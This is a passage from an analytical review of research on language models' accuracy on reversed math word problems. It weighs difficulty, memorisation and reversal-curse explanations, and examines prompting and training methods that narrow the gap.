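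This is good evidence that a careful adult could solve the altered problems, but it is weaker evidence about reversal. The 98.75% accuracy covers all eight changes, and only 50 of the 400 altered problems were reversals. An error rate of 1.25% amounts to five errors in 400 problems. If all five were on reversed problems, the adults solved 90% of those, a drop rate of 7%.

The figures also contain a mistake. Li and colleagues give the adults' accuracy as 97.65%, excluding the problems with a deleted fact. A perfect score on those would raise the average only to 97.9%, not to 98.75%. If 97.65% is right for the other seven changes, the adults could have solved as few as 84% of the reversed problems. That would be a drop rate of about 13%, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 15% in the same project.

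The adults probably did much better than this, since their errors were unlikely to all be on one kind of problem. But the baseline doesn't rule out a modest drop in human accuracy. It could also miss an increase in difficulty, because people who find grade-school problems easy may take longer over a harder one and still get it right. Li and colleagues recorded how long each answer took, and those times might show whether reversal required more effort.

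The reply about beginners is stronger. A first grader who solves "4 and 3 more" with counters but can't find a missing starting number has learned to act out a story, but may not yet see that 4, 3 and 7 are parts and a whole, which is what connects the two questions. If we would draw this conclusion about a child, then the fact that children fail too doesn't show that a model with the same failure understands the connection.

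However, this reply doesn't apply to every human failure. In the first group of algebra students, accuracy was 72% on problems with whole numbers and 46% on problems with decimals. Decimals don't change how the quantities are related, so much of that gap must come from slips in calculation. A reversed problem that replaces multiplication with division gives people more chances to slip, and may do the same for a model.

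Difficulty can't explain the most extreme results in models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo's loss on MultiArith problems with blanks. Rewording those problems with x removed most of the loss. The smaller losses on clearly worded problems are harder to interpret, because extra difficulty alone might cause losses of about that size.

### Estimating difficulty from other models' mistakes

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure difficulty directly. They defined the difficulty of a reversed problem as

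difficulty = 1 − average accuracy of the models on that problem.

Difficulty is scored from 0, for a problem that every model solves, to 1, for a problem that no model solves. The scores were then averaged over the problems in TF pairs, where a model solves the original and fails the reversed version. If those problems are unusually hard for models in general, difficulty is a natural explanation for the failures.

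The table compares their figures with the average difficulty of all the reversed problems in each set, calculated from the accuracies they also report.

| Benchmark | Reversed problems in TF pairs | All reversed problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MATH-500 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| MGSM, German | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| MGSM, English | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| MGSM, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.69 |

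The other MGSM languages fall between 0.44 and 0.59 for TF pairs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models fail on reversed AIME problems mainly because reversal makes the problems harder, but that something else must also contribute to failures on grade-school problems.

Their AIME figures don't support this conclusion well. A difficulty of about 0.8 is typical of all the reversed AIME problems, and the originals were at least as hard for these models. To show that reversal made a problem harder, they would have to compare its difficulty with that of the original. The MATH-500 figures support the conclusion better, because the failures are concentrated on problems that most models couldn't solve.

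A TF pair requires a correct answer to the original, which favours easy problems, and a wrong answer to the reversed version, which favours hard ones. In Swahili, where the models solved only 30.5% of the originals, the first effect may be stronger, which would explain why the reversed problems in TF pairs look easier than average.

The measure is also partly circular, because a model's failure raises the difficulty score that is then supposed to explain the failure. Suppose all three Gemma models fail a reversed problem because of a quirk in their shared training, and the other 17 models solve it. Its difficulty is 3/20 = 0.15, although the mathematics isn't hard. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that leaves out the model's whole family. The difficulty for Gemma would then be 0, and the failures would correctly be attributed to a cause within the family. They don't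 say which version their published figures use.

Leaving out the family doesn't remove the bias that comes from averaging over failures. Suppose 20 models solve two original problems, but 18 fail the reversed version of one and 2 fail the reversed version of the other. The reversed versions have difficulties of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. But 18 of the 20 TF pairs involve the harder problem, so the average over TF pairs is (18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.82. The failures seem to cluster on hard problems simply because each problem is counted once for every model that fails it.

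More fundamentally, this measure counts any widely shared failure as difficulty. If every family of models were bad at working backwards, easy reversed problems would still get high difficulty scores. So would faulty problems with several right answers, and problems whose solutions are too long for the token limit. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' results on reversed problems.

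### A fairer comparison

A better control would pair each reversed problem with a newly written ordinary problem that needs the same equation and the same number of steps. The reversed duck-egg problem with the price hidden requires calculating 18 / (16 − 3 − 4) = 2. In a matching problem, a coach might have 16 players, of whom 3 are ill and 4 are away, and the solver would find how much water each of the others gets if they share 18 litres equally. To match the fruit problem, a farmer might have 27 animals, made up of 15 goats, some sheep and half as many cows as sheep. The number of sheep is again the solution of 15 + 1.5x = 27.

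Suppose a model solves 90% of the originals and 70% of the reversed problems. If it solves 72% of the matched problems, almost all of the 20-point loss comes from the mathematics that reversal requires. If it solves 88% of them, 18 of the 20 points need another explanation, such as the model having memorised answers to the originals.

This comparison wouldn't show whether the order of the story causes trouble. To test that, researchers could borrow the design of Koedinger and Nathan, whose two problems about Ted use the same arithmetic but tell the story in opposite orders. A test with both controls could separate the effects of harder calculations, a story told backwards, and any earlier exposure to the original problem. No published test of language models on reversed problems seems to have done this.

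The matched problems would also need similar wording, length and kinds of number, since each of these can affect the score. Researchers would do better to try the new problems first on people, or on models not used in the main test, than to judge their difficulty by eye. When Nathan and colleagues asked 68 mathematics teachers to rank the six kinds of problem in their table, 84% correctly ranked start-unknown problems as harder. But the teachers also expected stories to be harder than equations, and the students found the opposite.

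Matching problems by difficulty is fairly simple at the grade-school level, where a short equation captures nearly all the work. It is much harder for contest problems, where the main difficulty may be finding the right idea. Two contest problems with equally long solutions can differ greatly in how hard that idea is to find.

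## Do the failures come from memorised answers or from training in one direction?

Neither explanation has strong evidence. Some models may well have memorised answers, but the signs researchers cite (repeated answers and failures shared by related models) have other plausible causes. Training in one direction helps explain why models can't recall some facts in reverse, but a reversed problem rarely tests that kind of recall because it states the facts needed to solve it.

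### Repeating the original answer

A model that remembers the answer to the duck-egg problem, 18, might still give it when the reversed problem asks for something else. Zhao and colleagues use the term *answer anchoring* for giving the original answer to a reversed problem.

They counted these repeats in their 20 models' answers. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the models' accuracy. Any answer that repeats the original one should be wrong, because the leak check is meant to reject any problem that states its own answer.

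| Source of the reversed problems | Year | Repeats, share of all answers | Repeats, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2021 | 2.9% | about 7% |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 1.4% | about 6% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 1.8% | about 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 2024 | 1.1% | about 1% |
| AIME 2025 | 2025 | 0.4% | about 0.5% |
| AgentCoMa | 2026 | 0.2% | about 0.3% |

Repeats are rarer on the newer benchmarks, especially as a share of wrong answers. This fits the memorisation explanation, since older problems have had more time to get into training data.

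In one example, the answer to the original problem was 20 and the answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model correctly worked out that Harry gets 101 feet and that 100 − 101 = −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, wrote 100 − |−1| = 20, and answered 20. But 100 − |−1| is 99, so the 20 can't have come from the calculation.

Repeated answers that came with faulty arithmetic were rare. On reversed GSM8K problems, they made up about one in 400 of all answers and 17% of the repeated answers.

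The model may have remembered the 20, but the number was also in the question, because every reversed problem states the original answer. After rejecting −1, the model needed another number and could have copied 20 from the question. A model that had never seen the original problem could have done the same.

### Copying or remembering?

GSM-Symbolic, the set of GSM8K problems with new numbers, helps separate the two explanations because its text doesn't state the old answer. Models still gave the old answer 1.8% of the time, slightly more often than on the rewritten reversed problems (1.4%). Some of the 1.8% may be correct, since new numbers can produce the same result.

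Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that models give the original answer more often when a problem is reversed than when its numbers are changed. This is true only of their plain version, where the rate of original answers was 5.7%. That version keeps the original question, so a model may have answered it instead of the reversed one.

The trend with benchmark age is also hard to interpret, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. Answers in MATH-500 are often small numbers, which a model can reach by accident. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so an accidental match is much less likely. Many wrong AIME answers were probably cut off by the length limit, so they couldn't count as repeats. The AIME 2025 figure comes from only about 22 repeats among 5,600 answers.

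In TF pairs, the model solves the original problem but fails the reversed version. On MATH-500, only 1.5% of these failures repeated the original answer, compared with about 7% of all wrong answers. If memory were the cause, repeats should be most common in TF pairs, because a model that remembers an answer should get the original right. Many of the repeats must have come from problems whose original version the model also failed, where it had no correct answer to remember.

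On MGSM, too, the rate is lower for TF failures (1.3% to 3.7%, depending on the language) than for all wrong answers (about 5%). On AIME 2025 and AgentCoMa, the rate is higher for TF failures, but the AIME figure is based on only a handful of answers, and the AgentCoMa figure comes from the same table row as the implausible accuracy of 1.6%.

The differences between languages don't fit memorisation well either. The models' training data is most likely to have included these grade-school problems in English, where 1.7% of TF failures repeated the original answer. The highest rates were in Swahili (3.7%), Telugu (2.7%) and Bengali (2.3%), the three languages in which models solved the fewest originals. A model that can only partly interpret a question may pick a number from it.

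None of this rules out memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original answer can fail the reversed problem without repeating that answer. A model might have memorised 18 as the answer to the duck-egg problem but be unable to solve problems of that kind. It would then get the original right and could answer the reversed version with 9, 162 or any other number.

More than 96% of TF failures on every benchmark gave something other than the original answer. Memorisation could have caused some of these failures, but so could harder mathematics or an ordinary slip. Counting how often the original answer is repeated is therefore a poor way to measure memorisation, whether the count is high or low.

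### Failures that related models share

The other evidence for memorisation is that models from the same family tend to fail the same reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues measured this overlap with the *Jaccard similarity*, described earlier for MATH-500 and AIME 2025. It is the number of problems that are TF for both models divided by the number that are TF for at least one.

For example, one model might have 6 TF problems and another 8, with 4 in common. Together they have 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 different TF problems, so the similarity is 4 / 10 = 0.4. Over all the benchmarks, the similarity averaged 0.284 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.161 for pairs from different families.

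Memorised answers could produce this difference, but so could other things that models in a family share, such as training methods.

The difference was largest on AIME 2025, the newest of the competition sets. On GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, the averages were 0.144 and 0.104, close enough for chance to explain. We would expect a large difference on GSM8K if the main cause were that models had memorised the same answers. These results are only weak evidence against memorisation, because strong models fail so few reversed GSM8K problems that the overlap between their failures is hard to measure.

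Differences in ability probably explain part of the result on AIME 2025. A problem can be TF for a model only if the model solved the original. Llama3.2-3B and Mistral-7B solved none of the original AIME 2025 problems, so they had no TF problems to share with DeepSeek-R1-32B, which was right 42% of the time.

The measure is also low whenever one set is much bigger than the other. If one model has 2 TF problems and another has those 2 and 8 more, the similarity is only 0.2. Models in the same family are often closer in ability than models from different families, which raises their similarity even if they haven't memorised the same answers. A fairer test would compare each model with models from other families that solved about as many originals.

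Zhao and colleagues call their evidence on memorisation "suggestive rather than conclusive". They say confirming it would require access to the models' training data, which most developers don't release.

### The reversal curse

The second explanation comes from research on how models learn facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented 30 celebrities whose names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. They wrote each fact in 30 different ways and fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on the resulting text. Then they asked the model about each person in both directions.

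| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. But in reverse, models trained on text with the name before the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts in both orders didn't help.

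Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time. When they named each of those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son.

This second experiment is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing personal information. However, older Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

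### Why the curse happens

Most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed what this does in very simple models. In the simplest case, the model has a table of scores in which W(A, B) is the score for word B after word A. The probability of B after A is

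P(B | A) = exp(W(A, B)) / the sum of exp(W(A, v)) over every word v.

Training on "A is B" raises the score W(A, B) but not the score for the reverse, W(B, A), which is a separate entry in the table.

Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer version of the transformer, the usual design for language models, under some simplifying assumptions. As training continues, the probability the model assigns to the correct word approaches 1 in the trained direction. In the other direction, it never rises above 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from the M words in the model's vocabulary. They found the same pattern in experiments with 24-layer transformers.

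If next-word prediction is the cause, a different way of training should help. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* using GLM, a model that can also learn by filling in blanks from the text on both sides. The training text gave the names of invented people before their descriptions. After next-word training, GLM never produced the correct name from a description. After blank-filling training, the smaller of two versions did so 88% of the time and the larger one 74%.

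However, next-word prediction doesn't make the curse inevitable. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the usual training but added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about how people are related, yet adding them raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. Their analysis of a one-layer model suggests that the extra sentences change which solution the training reaches, so that the model also stores the reverse link.

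Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse arises because a model's internal representations of a concept are inconsistent and mixed up with those of other concepts. On this view, next-word prediction is at most part of the cause.

### From facts to calculations

Guo and colleagues argue that the curse extends to mathematical reasoning. During training, a model learns to write each word of a solution from the question and the words already written. In symbols, training increases

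log P(solution | question) = Σ log P(wordₜ | question, word₁, …, wordₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every word in the solution. Guo and colleagues say that this teaches the model to go from conditions to conclusions, but not back again.

They illustrate this with the problem about Morisette's and Kael's fruit, whose solution ends by adding 13 and 14 to get 27. This solution trains a model to write 27 after 13 and 14, but not to recover 13 and 14 from 27.

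The main objection is that the reversal curse affects facts a model must recall from training, while a reversed problem states its facts in the prompt. If the duck-egg problem hides the number of eggs laid, for example, the text still gives every other number, including the $18. Each line of the solution follows from the text before it, so a model can write the solution from left to right like any other. The order is backward only relative to the original problem, which the model may never have seen.

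Berglund and colleagues themselves found that the curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt, the text given to the model. They showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement about an invented person and asked for the same fact in reverse. They tested four sizes of the model in both directions. The smallest model scored 97% in one direction, and the other seven scores were all 100%.

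In a larger test, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used the same invented celebrities with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was almost always wrong on the reversed questions after fine-tuning on the facts, but almost always right when all the facts were in the prompt instead. In theoretical work, Zhu and colleagues also found no reversal curse when the information was in the prompt, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) treats recall from training and use of the prompt as separate cases.

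These results show that a model trained from left to right can use a fact stated in the prompt in either direction, so the reversal curse as Berglund's team defined it can't explain most failures on reversed grade-school problems. They don't show that reversed mathematics is easy, because finding a name in the prompt takes much less work than solving an equation.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), also treats the two separately. It lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure of language models, and reversed mathematics problems among the changes used to test whether a model's performance is robust.

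### Do the two failures respond to the same training?

The two failures seem to have different causes, because similar training affected them differently. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order did not enable it to answer questions in the other order. But when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on ordinary GSM8K problems, its score on reversed ones tripled.

Lv and colleagues compared the two failures more directly. They adapted their blank-filling method for Llama models and tested it on both invented people and GSM8K. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

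| Test | Next-word training | With blank-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Name from description (reversed) | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Original GSM8K problems | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Reversed GSM8K problems | 5.3% | 6.5% |

Blank-filling removed most of the reversal curse for names but raised the score on reversed mathematics by only 1.2 points, or about 15 more correct answers on the 1,270 reversed problems that Yu and colleagues had built. Lv and colleagues found this gain statistically significant and present it as a sign of more versatile reasoning, but nearly all of the gap between original and reversed problems remains.

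The left-to-right explanation can still be reasonably defended. Llama learned about the invented people entirely during fine-tuning, so blank-filling could affect everything it knew about them. It had learned most of its language and arithmetic earlier, through next-word prediction, and a short period of blank-filling may not undo that. Even on names, blank-filling didn't always work. When the description came before the name in training, the model still rarely produced the description correctly from the name. The experiment therefore counts against a shared cause but doesn't rule one out.

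A weaker form of the argument by Guo and colleagues is more plausible. Training data may contain many more solutions that go from the parts to a total than from a total back to the parts. A model would then have less practice with the reasoning that some reversed problems need. This weakness would come from the mix of solutions in the data, so a model trained to fill in blanks could have it too. This explanation would also fit the way progress on ordinary GSM8K problems carries over to reversed ones, since both use much of the same arithmetic and reading.

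The reversal curse could still matter when a model needs a fact that isn't in the problem. For example, a model may have read "7! = 5,040" many times but seldom seen a sentence that starts with 5,040 and leads to 7. If a reversed problem gives 5,040 and hides the 7, the model may have difficulty recalling the 7. It can still multiply 1 × 2 × 3 and so on until it reaches 5,040, so the curse would slow it down but not necessarily keep it from finding the answer.

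Common-sense knowledge is harder to recover by calculation. That might partly explain why some strong models lost so much accuracy on AgentCoMa, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Changing the numbers before reversing a problem would show whether a repeated answer comes from memory or from the prompt. In the duck-egg problem with new numbers, Janet sells her eggs at $3 each and makes $27. The reversed problem would give the $27 and hide the price, so the correct answer would be 3. An answer of 27 is probably copied from the prompt, while an answer of 18, which appears nowhere in the prompt, may come from memory of the original problem's answer. A few answers of 18 would occur by chance, so researchers would need to compare their rate with that of other wrong numbers.

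Writing both versions of a problem after a model's training has ended would test memorisation more broadly, because the model couldn't have memorised either answer. If the gap between original and reversed problems disappeared, that would point to memorisation; otherwise, the gap would need another cause, such as harder mathematics or a lack of practice. But new problems can still closely resemble old ones, so this test is better at detecting memorised answers than memorised methods.

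For models with public training data, researchers could search that data for each original problem and check whether TF failures are more common among the problems they find. But problems that people copy often may also be easier or better written. A controlled experiment would avoid this confound. Researchers could write a few hundred new problems, fine-tune a model on a random half of them with their answers, and then test it on the original and reversed versions of them all. If TF failures are more common in the half the model was trained on, then that training caused the difference, unless it arose by chance.

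Testing the left-to-right explanation properly would require training two models from scratch on the same text, one to predict the next word and the other to fill in blanks. If the order of prediction matters, the second model should lose less accuracy when problems are reversed. To test the weaker explanation, researchers could keep next-word prediction and vary how many of the training solutions work back from a total. That would show how much of the gap comes from having too few such solutions in the training text.

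## Do prompting and training on reversed problems close the gap?

Prompting and training on reversed problems both narrow the gap, but no study seems to show either one closing it completely. Better prompts and repeated attempts raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on one set of reversed problems from 11% to 65%. A small Llama model trained on data that included reversed problems had a performance drop rate of 23%, compared with 53% after ordinary training. Most later projects scored their trained models mainly on ordinary problems, so we can't tell how the gap changed.

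### Handing over the algebra

Besides rewording the question with x, Deb and colleagues tried several other ways to help GPT-3.5-Turbo solve their blanked GSM8K problems. These experiments help show which part of the task was hard for the model.

In one method, the model only writes equations, and an algebra program called SymPy solves them. If the number of eggs laid is the unknown in the duck-egg problem, the model writes (x − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 and SymPy returns 16. The model still has to understand the story, but it doesn't have to work out which steps to undo.

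In another, the model writes a short Python program that calculates the answer. This did not help by itself, probably because an ordinary program calculates a result from known numbers. The model still has to work out how to get the unknown from those numbers before it can write the program. A third method combines the two, with a Python program that sets up equations and calls SymPy.

The last method, Check Your Work, has the model propose a number, put it in the blank and solve the original problem. If the result doesn't match the stated answer, the model tries again. The table gives the share of reversed GSM8K problems solved with each method.

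| Method | With the blank | After rewording with x |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 10.8% | 36.1% |
| Python program | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Equations for SymPy | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Python program that calls SymPy | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Check Your Work | – | 41.8% |

Having the model write equations for SymPy added about 21 points when the problem had a blank, but only 5 after rewording. The model has to name the unknown to write an equation, and naming it probably accounts for much of the larger gain, rather than SymPy's algebra.

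### Why checking is easier than solving

Suppose a model proposes that Janet charges $3 an egg. To check this, it calculates 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and 9 × $3 = $27, which isn't $18, so the price is wrong. Every step of the check follows the order of the story and uses only known numbers. To find the price directly, the model has to decide where to start and which operations to reverse.

This fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo could judge most proposed numbers correctly even when it couldn't find the right one. The check also needs no answer key, since every reversed problem includes the original answer. But it can't help when the hidden number has no effect on that answer. In the problem about children on a bus, any number that is 2 or more would pass.

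Deb and colleagues built their strongest method around this check. They took three of the methods above (written reasoning, equations, and the program that calls SymPy), reworded each problem with x, and ran each method three times, which gave nine answers per problem. An answer's share of the nine is the first estimate of its chance of being right. The model then checks each different answer, and Bayes' rule updates the estimate:

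P(right, given the check) = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s)).

Here s is the answer's share of the nine, a is how often the check gives this verdict on right answers, and b is how often it does so on wrong ones. Deb and colleagues estimated a and b from 100 problems they kept out of the test.

Suppose five of the nine answers put the price of Janet's eggs at $4, three put it at $2 and one at $9. A majority vote would choose $4. In the earlier experiment, the model accepted 76% of correct numbers and 7% of wrong ones. If it accepts $2 and rejects $4, the estimated probability that $2 is correct rises from 33% to 84% and the estimate for $4 falls from 56% to 25%, so the method chooses $2.

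This ensemble solved 65.33% of the reversed GSM8K problems. A plain majority vote over the same nine answers solved 58.3%, and the best single method solved 48.6%, so voting contributed more than the check. On MultiArith the check added almost nothing, because voting alone already solved 92.0%.

The 65.33% is higher than the model's 58.4% on the original problems, but this doesn't mean the gap had closed, because the model gave only one answer to each original, with no algebra program, voting or checking. Similar help raises accuracy on original problems too. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a vote over ten solutions raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the original GSM8K problems from 77.2% to 81.9%. A fair comparison would give the model the same help in both directions.

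Deb and colleagues also hid a whole phrase instead of a number in 100 problems. In one, a football team plays 22 games and wins 15, and the hidden phrase is "They won 8 more than they lost". The model filled the gap with "They won 15 games". Deb and colleagues counted this as correct because it leads to the right answer, but the model had only copied the answer into the story. With written reasoning alone, 14 of the model's 22 successes came from copying the answer this way. Their ensemble succeeded on about 61% of the problems, with only about five cases of copying.

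### Working backwards to check an answer

Self-Verification, by Weng and colleagues, and FOBAR, a simpler version by Jiang and colleagues, instead use reversal to improve a model's answers to ordinary problems. The model assumes that a candidate answer is right, hides one of the numbers in the problem, and checks whether it can recover that number.

FOBAR gives each candidate answer A two scores:

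F(A) = the share of the model's ordinary solutions that end in A

B(A) = A's share of all the successful recoveries of hidden numbers.

It then picks the candidate with the highest √(F(A) × B(A)). This is the α = 0.5 case of a more general score, F(A)^α × B(A)^(1 − α). Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of α.

In their example, the sum of three consecutive odd numbers is 69, and the question asks for the smallest. The answer is 21, since 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. The model answered 21 in only 16 of its 40 solutions and 23, the middle number, in the other 24. With the 69 hidden, the model then tried each candidate ten times. It got 69 every time with 21 as the smallest number, and 75 every time with 23 (23 + 25 + 27).

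So F(21) is 0.4 and B(21) is 1, for a score of √0.4 = 0.63. F(23) is higher, at 0.6, but B(23) is practically zero, so the score of 23 is too. FOBAR chooses 21, whereas a majority vote would have chosen 23.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary problems, including averages over six collections.

| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-3.5-Turbo, average | GPT-4, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 77.2 | 82.7 | 90.6 |
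| Majority vote | 81.9 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Self-Verification | 74.9 | 83.2 | 90.7 |
| FOBAR | 85.1 | 86.6 | 91.4 |

FOBAR beat a majority vote by about one point on average for GPT-3.5-Turbo and by less for GPT-4. Self-Verification, which ranks the two most popular candidates by a backward check alone, did worse than the vote. Jiang and colleagues credit FOBAR's better results to its simpler wording and its use of both the forward votes and the backward check. The wording may matter more, because FOBAR's backward check alone averaged 86.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

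FOBAR also takes far more computation than the majority vote. For each candidate answer, the model solves for each hidden number eight times, which adds about 30 solutions per candidate on GSM8K. The majority vote used ten solutions in all for these two models. Using the extra computation to generate more ordinary solutions wouldn't have helped much, though, because the vote's accuracy had stopped rising.

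No such check can find an answer that the model never produced. With a different set of worked examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's majority vote was wrong on 505 problems across the six collections, and on 211 of those, none of the model's solutions was right. FOBAR reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

This method works even though the same models did badly on reversed problems, because it only needs the right candidate to lead back to the hidden number more often than a wrong one. In these tests, the right candidate did so about twice as often.

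### Training a Llama model in both directions

Guo and colleagues blamed failures on reversed problems on left-to-right training, so they added a second training task. They split each solution into steps, hid some at random, and had the model write the missing steps while it could see the others, including later ones. In the problem about Morisette's and Kael's fruit, the model might see the last step, 13 + 14 = 27, and have to write the earlier step that produced the 13. The full objective is

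ordinary next-word objective + α × objective for the missing steps,

and of the values they tried between 0.2 and 0.8, α = 0.4 worked best on ordinary problems. After training, the model writes its solutions from left to right as usual.

They compared this with the training data from Yu and colleagues' MetaMath project, which includes reversed problems. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Guo and colleagues' GSM8K problems.

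| Training | Original | Reversed | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GSM8K solutions | 46.0 | 21.7 | 53% |
| Ordinary solutions, two-directional objective | 52.1 | 25.7 | 51% |
| MetaMath's data | 65.0 | 50.0 | 23% |
| MetaMath's data, two-directional objective | 68.0 | 55.7 | 18% |

With ordinary solutions, the two-directional objective improved the model's performance on both original and reversed problems but barely changed the drop rate. With MetaMath's data, the drop rate fell by more than half. The final model solved more reversed GSM8K problems than GPT-3.5-Turbo (55.7% against 52.2%), but fewer of the originals.

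The objective helped Flan-T5-3B, the small Google model, more. Its score rose from 28.0% to 35.3% on the original problems and from 8.2% to 17.4% on the reversed ones, which lowered its drop rate from 71% to 51%. Learning to fill in missing steps may help a model that is especially weak on reversed problems, but it only brought Flan-T5's drop rate to about the same level as Llama's after ordinary training.

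### How much of MetaMath's gain came from reversed problems?

Of MetaMath's 395,000 training examples, 110,000 are reversed problems, 155,000 are extra solutions to original problems, and 130,000 are paraphrased problems with solutions. Ordinary training on GSM8K solutions used only 7,473 problems. Some of the rise from 21.7% to 50.0% must have come from having over 50 times as many examples, many of them from the harder MATH collection.

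But more practice on ordinary problems is unlikely to explain the lower drop rate. WizardMath, which had extra training without this reversed data, still had a drop rate of 54%. Llama trained on MetaMath's data scored 8 points higher than WizardMath on the original problems and 24 points higher on the reversed ones. The reversed examples are the most likely reason its lead was larger on the reversed problems.

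Training on reversed problems also helped with ordinary problems. Yu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on different mixtures of their GSM8K data. The model scored 60.6% on the original test problems after training on extra solutions and paraphrases, and 64.4% after training on reversed problems as well. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the model had already trained on 80,000 extra solutions, 20,000 more added only 0.1 points, while 20,000 reversed problems added 2.3 or 2.6, depending on the template. Yu and colleagues didn't report scores on reversed problems for these mixtures, so we can't say exactly how much each type of data contributed to the smaller gap.

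Training on MetaMath's two fixed templates evidently helped the model solve Guo and colleagues' fully rewritten problems, so the improvement wasn't limited to one way of wording the question.

### Smaller gains in 2025

In *BackMATH*, Zhang and Xiong (2025) built about 14,000 reversed problems with 100,000 reasoning steps. They used these to fine-tune a model and then to train it by reinforcement learning, with a second model judging the quality of reversed problems. The trained model scored 68.1% on GSM8K and 21.9% on MATH, 1.6 and 2.1 points above the previous best, which was apparently the 7-billion-parameter model for which Yu and colleagues report 66.5% and 19.8%. These scores show that training on reversed problems can help with ordinary mathematics, but they don't measure the gap between original and reversed problems because both benchmarks contain only original ones.

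In *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called RevThink on Guo and colleagues' reversed GSM8K problems. For each training problem, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a solution, a reversed question and a solution to that question. A small model, either Mistral-7B or Gemma-7B, then learned to produce all three. They compared RevThink with training on one or two of Gemini's ordinary solutions per problem.

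| Training | Reversed GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| One ordinary solution per problem | 27.5% |
| An extra ordinary solution per problem | 29.0% |
| RevThink | 32.1% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary solutions, and RevThink scored about three points higher than the best alternative. On the original test problems, RevThink scored 60.9% with Mistral and 57.2% with Gemma. Compared with either score, the reversed score implies a drop rate of about 45%, much higher than the 23% with MetaMath's data. The amount of practice may explain the difference. RevThink makes one reversed question per problem, so it could have produced at most about 7,500 from GSM8K, compared with MetaMath's 110,000 from GSM8K and MATH.

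A Mistral model trained only to answer reversed questions scored 54.7% on the original GSM8K problems, the same as with no training, and did worse on some tests outside mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that reversed questions differ too much from the ones the model will face. On MATH, their full method helped most with prealgebra, precalculus and counting, and made no clear difference in number theory. They point out that number theory problems are often hard to invert.

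### A reinforcement learning test

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four small models on 1,000 GSM8K training problems plus a reversed version of each. As a control, they trained the same models on the 1,000 originals, each included twice, so that both sets contained 2,000 items. They tested each model on the original versions of six benchmarks, which gives 24 comparisons.

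The paper reports that reversed problems beat the duplicates in 17 of the 24 comparisons, but its published scores show 18 wins, one tie and five losses. This apparently strong result has several problems.

The duplicates are a weak control. In 14 of the 24 comparisons, models scored lower after training on them than before. Scoring higher than this control may therefore show only that training on repeated problems does harm. A thousand new GSM8K problems would have been a better control, and the training set has plenty of unused ones.

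Zhao and colleagues also saved each model at several points during training and, for each benchmark, reported the version that scored best on it. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported results. Because they did this for both training sets, it doesn't necessarily favour the reversed problems over the duplicates, but it does favour both over the untrained model, which had only one version.

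Many of the wins are also tiny. Seven of the 18 are on AIME, where one more correct answer out of 280 raises the score by 0.4 points. Three of those seven wins are by that margin. Without AIME, training on reversed problems won 11 comparisons and lost five. If the two kinds of training were equally good and the comparisons independent, it would win at least 11 of those 16 about one time in ten.

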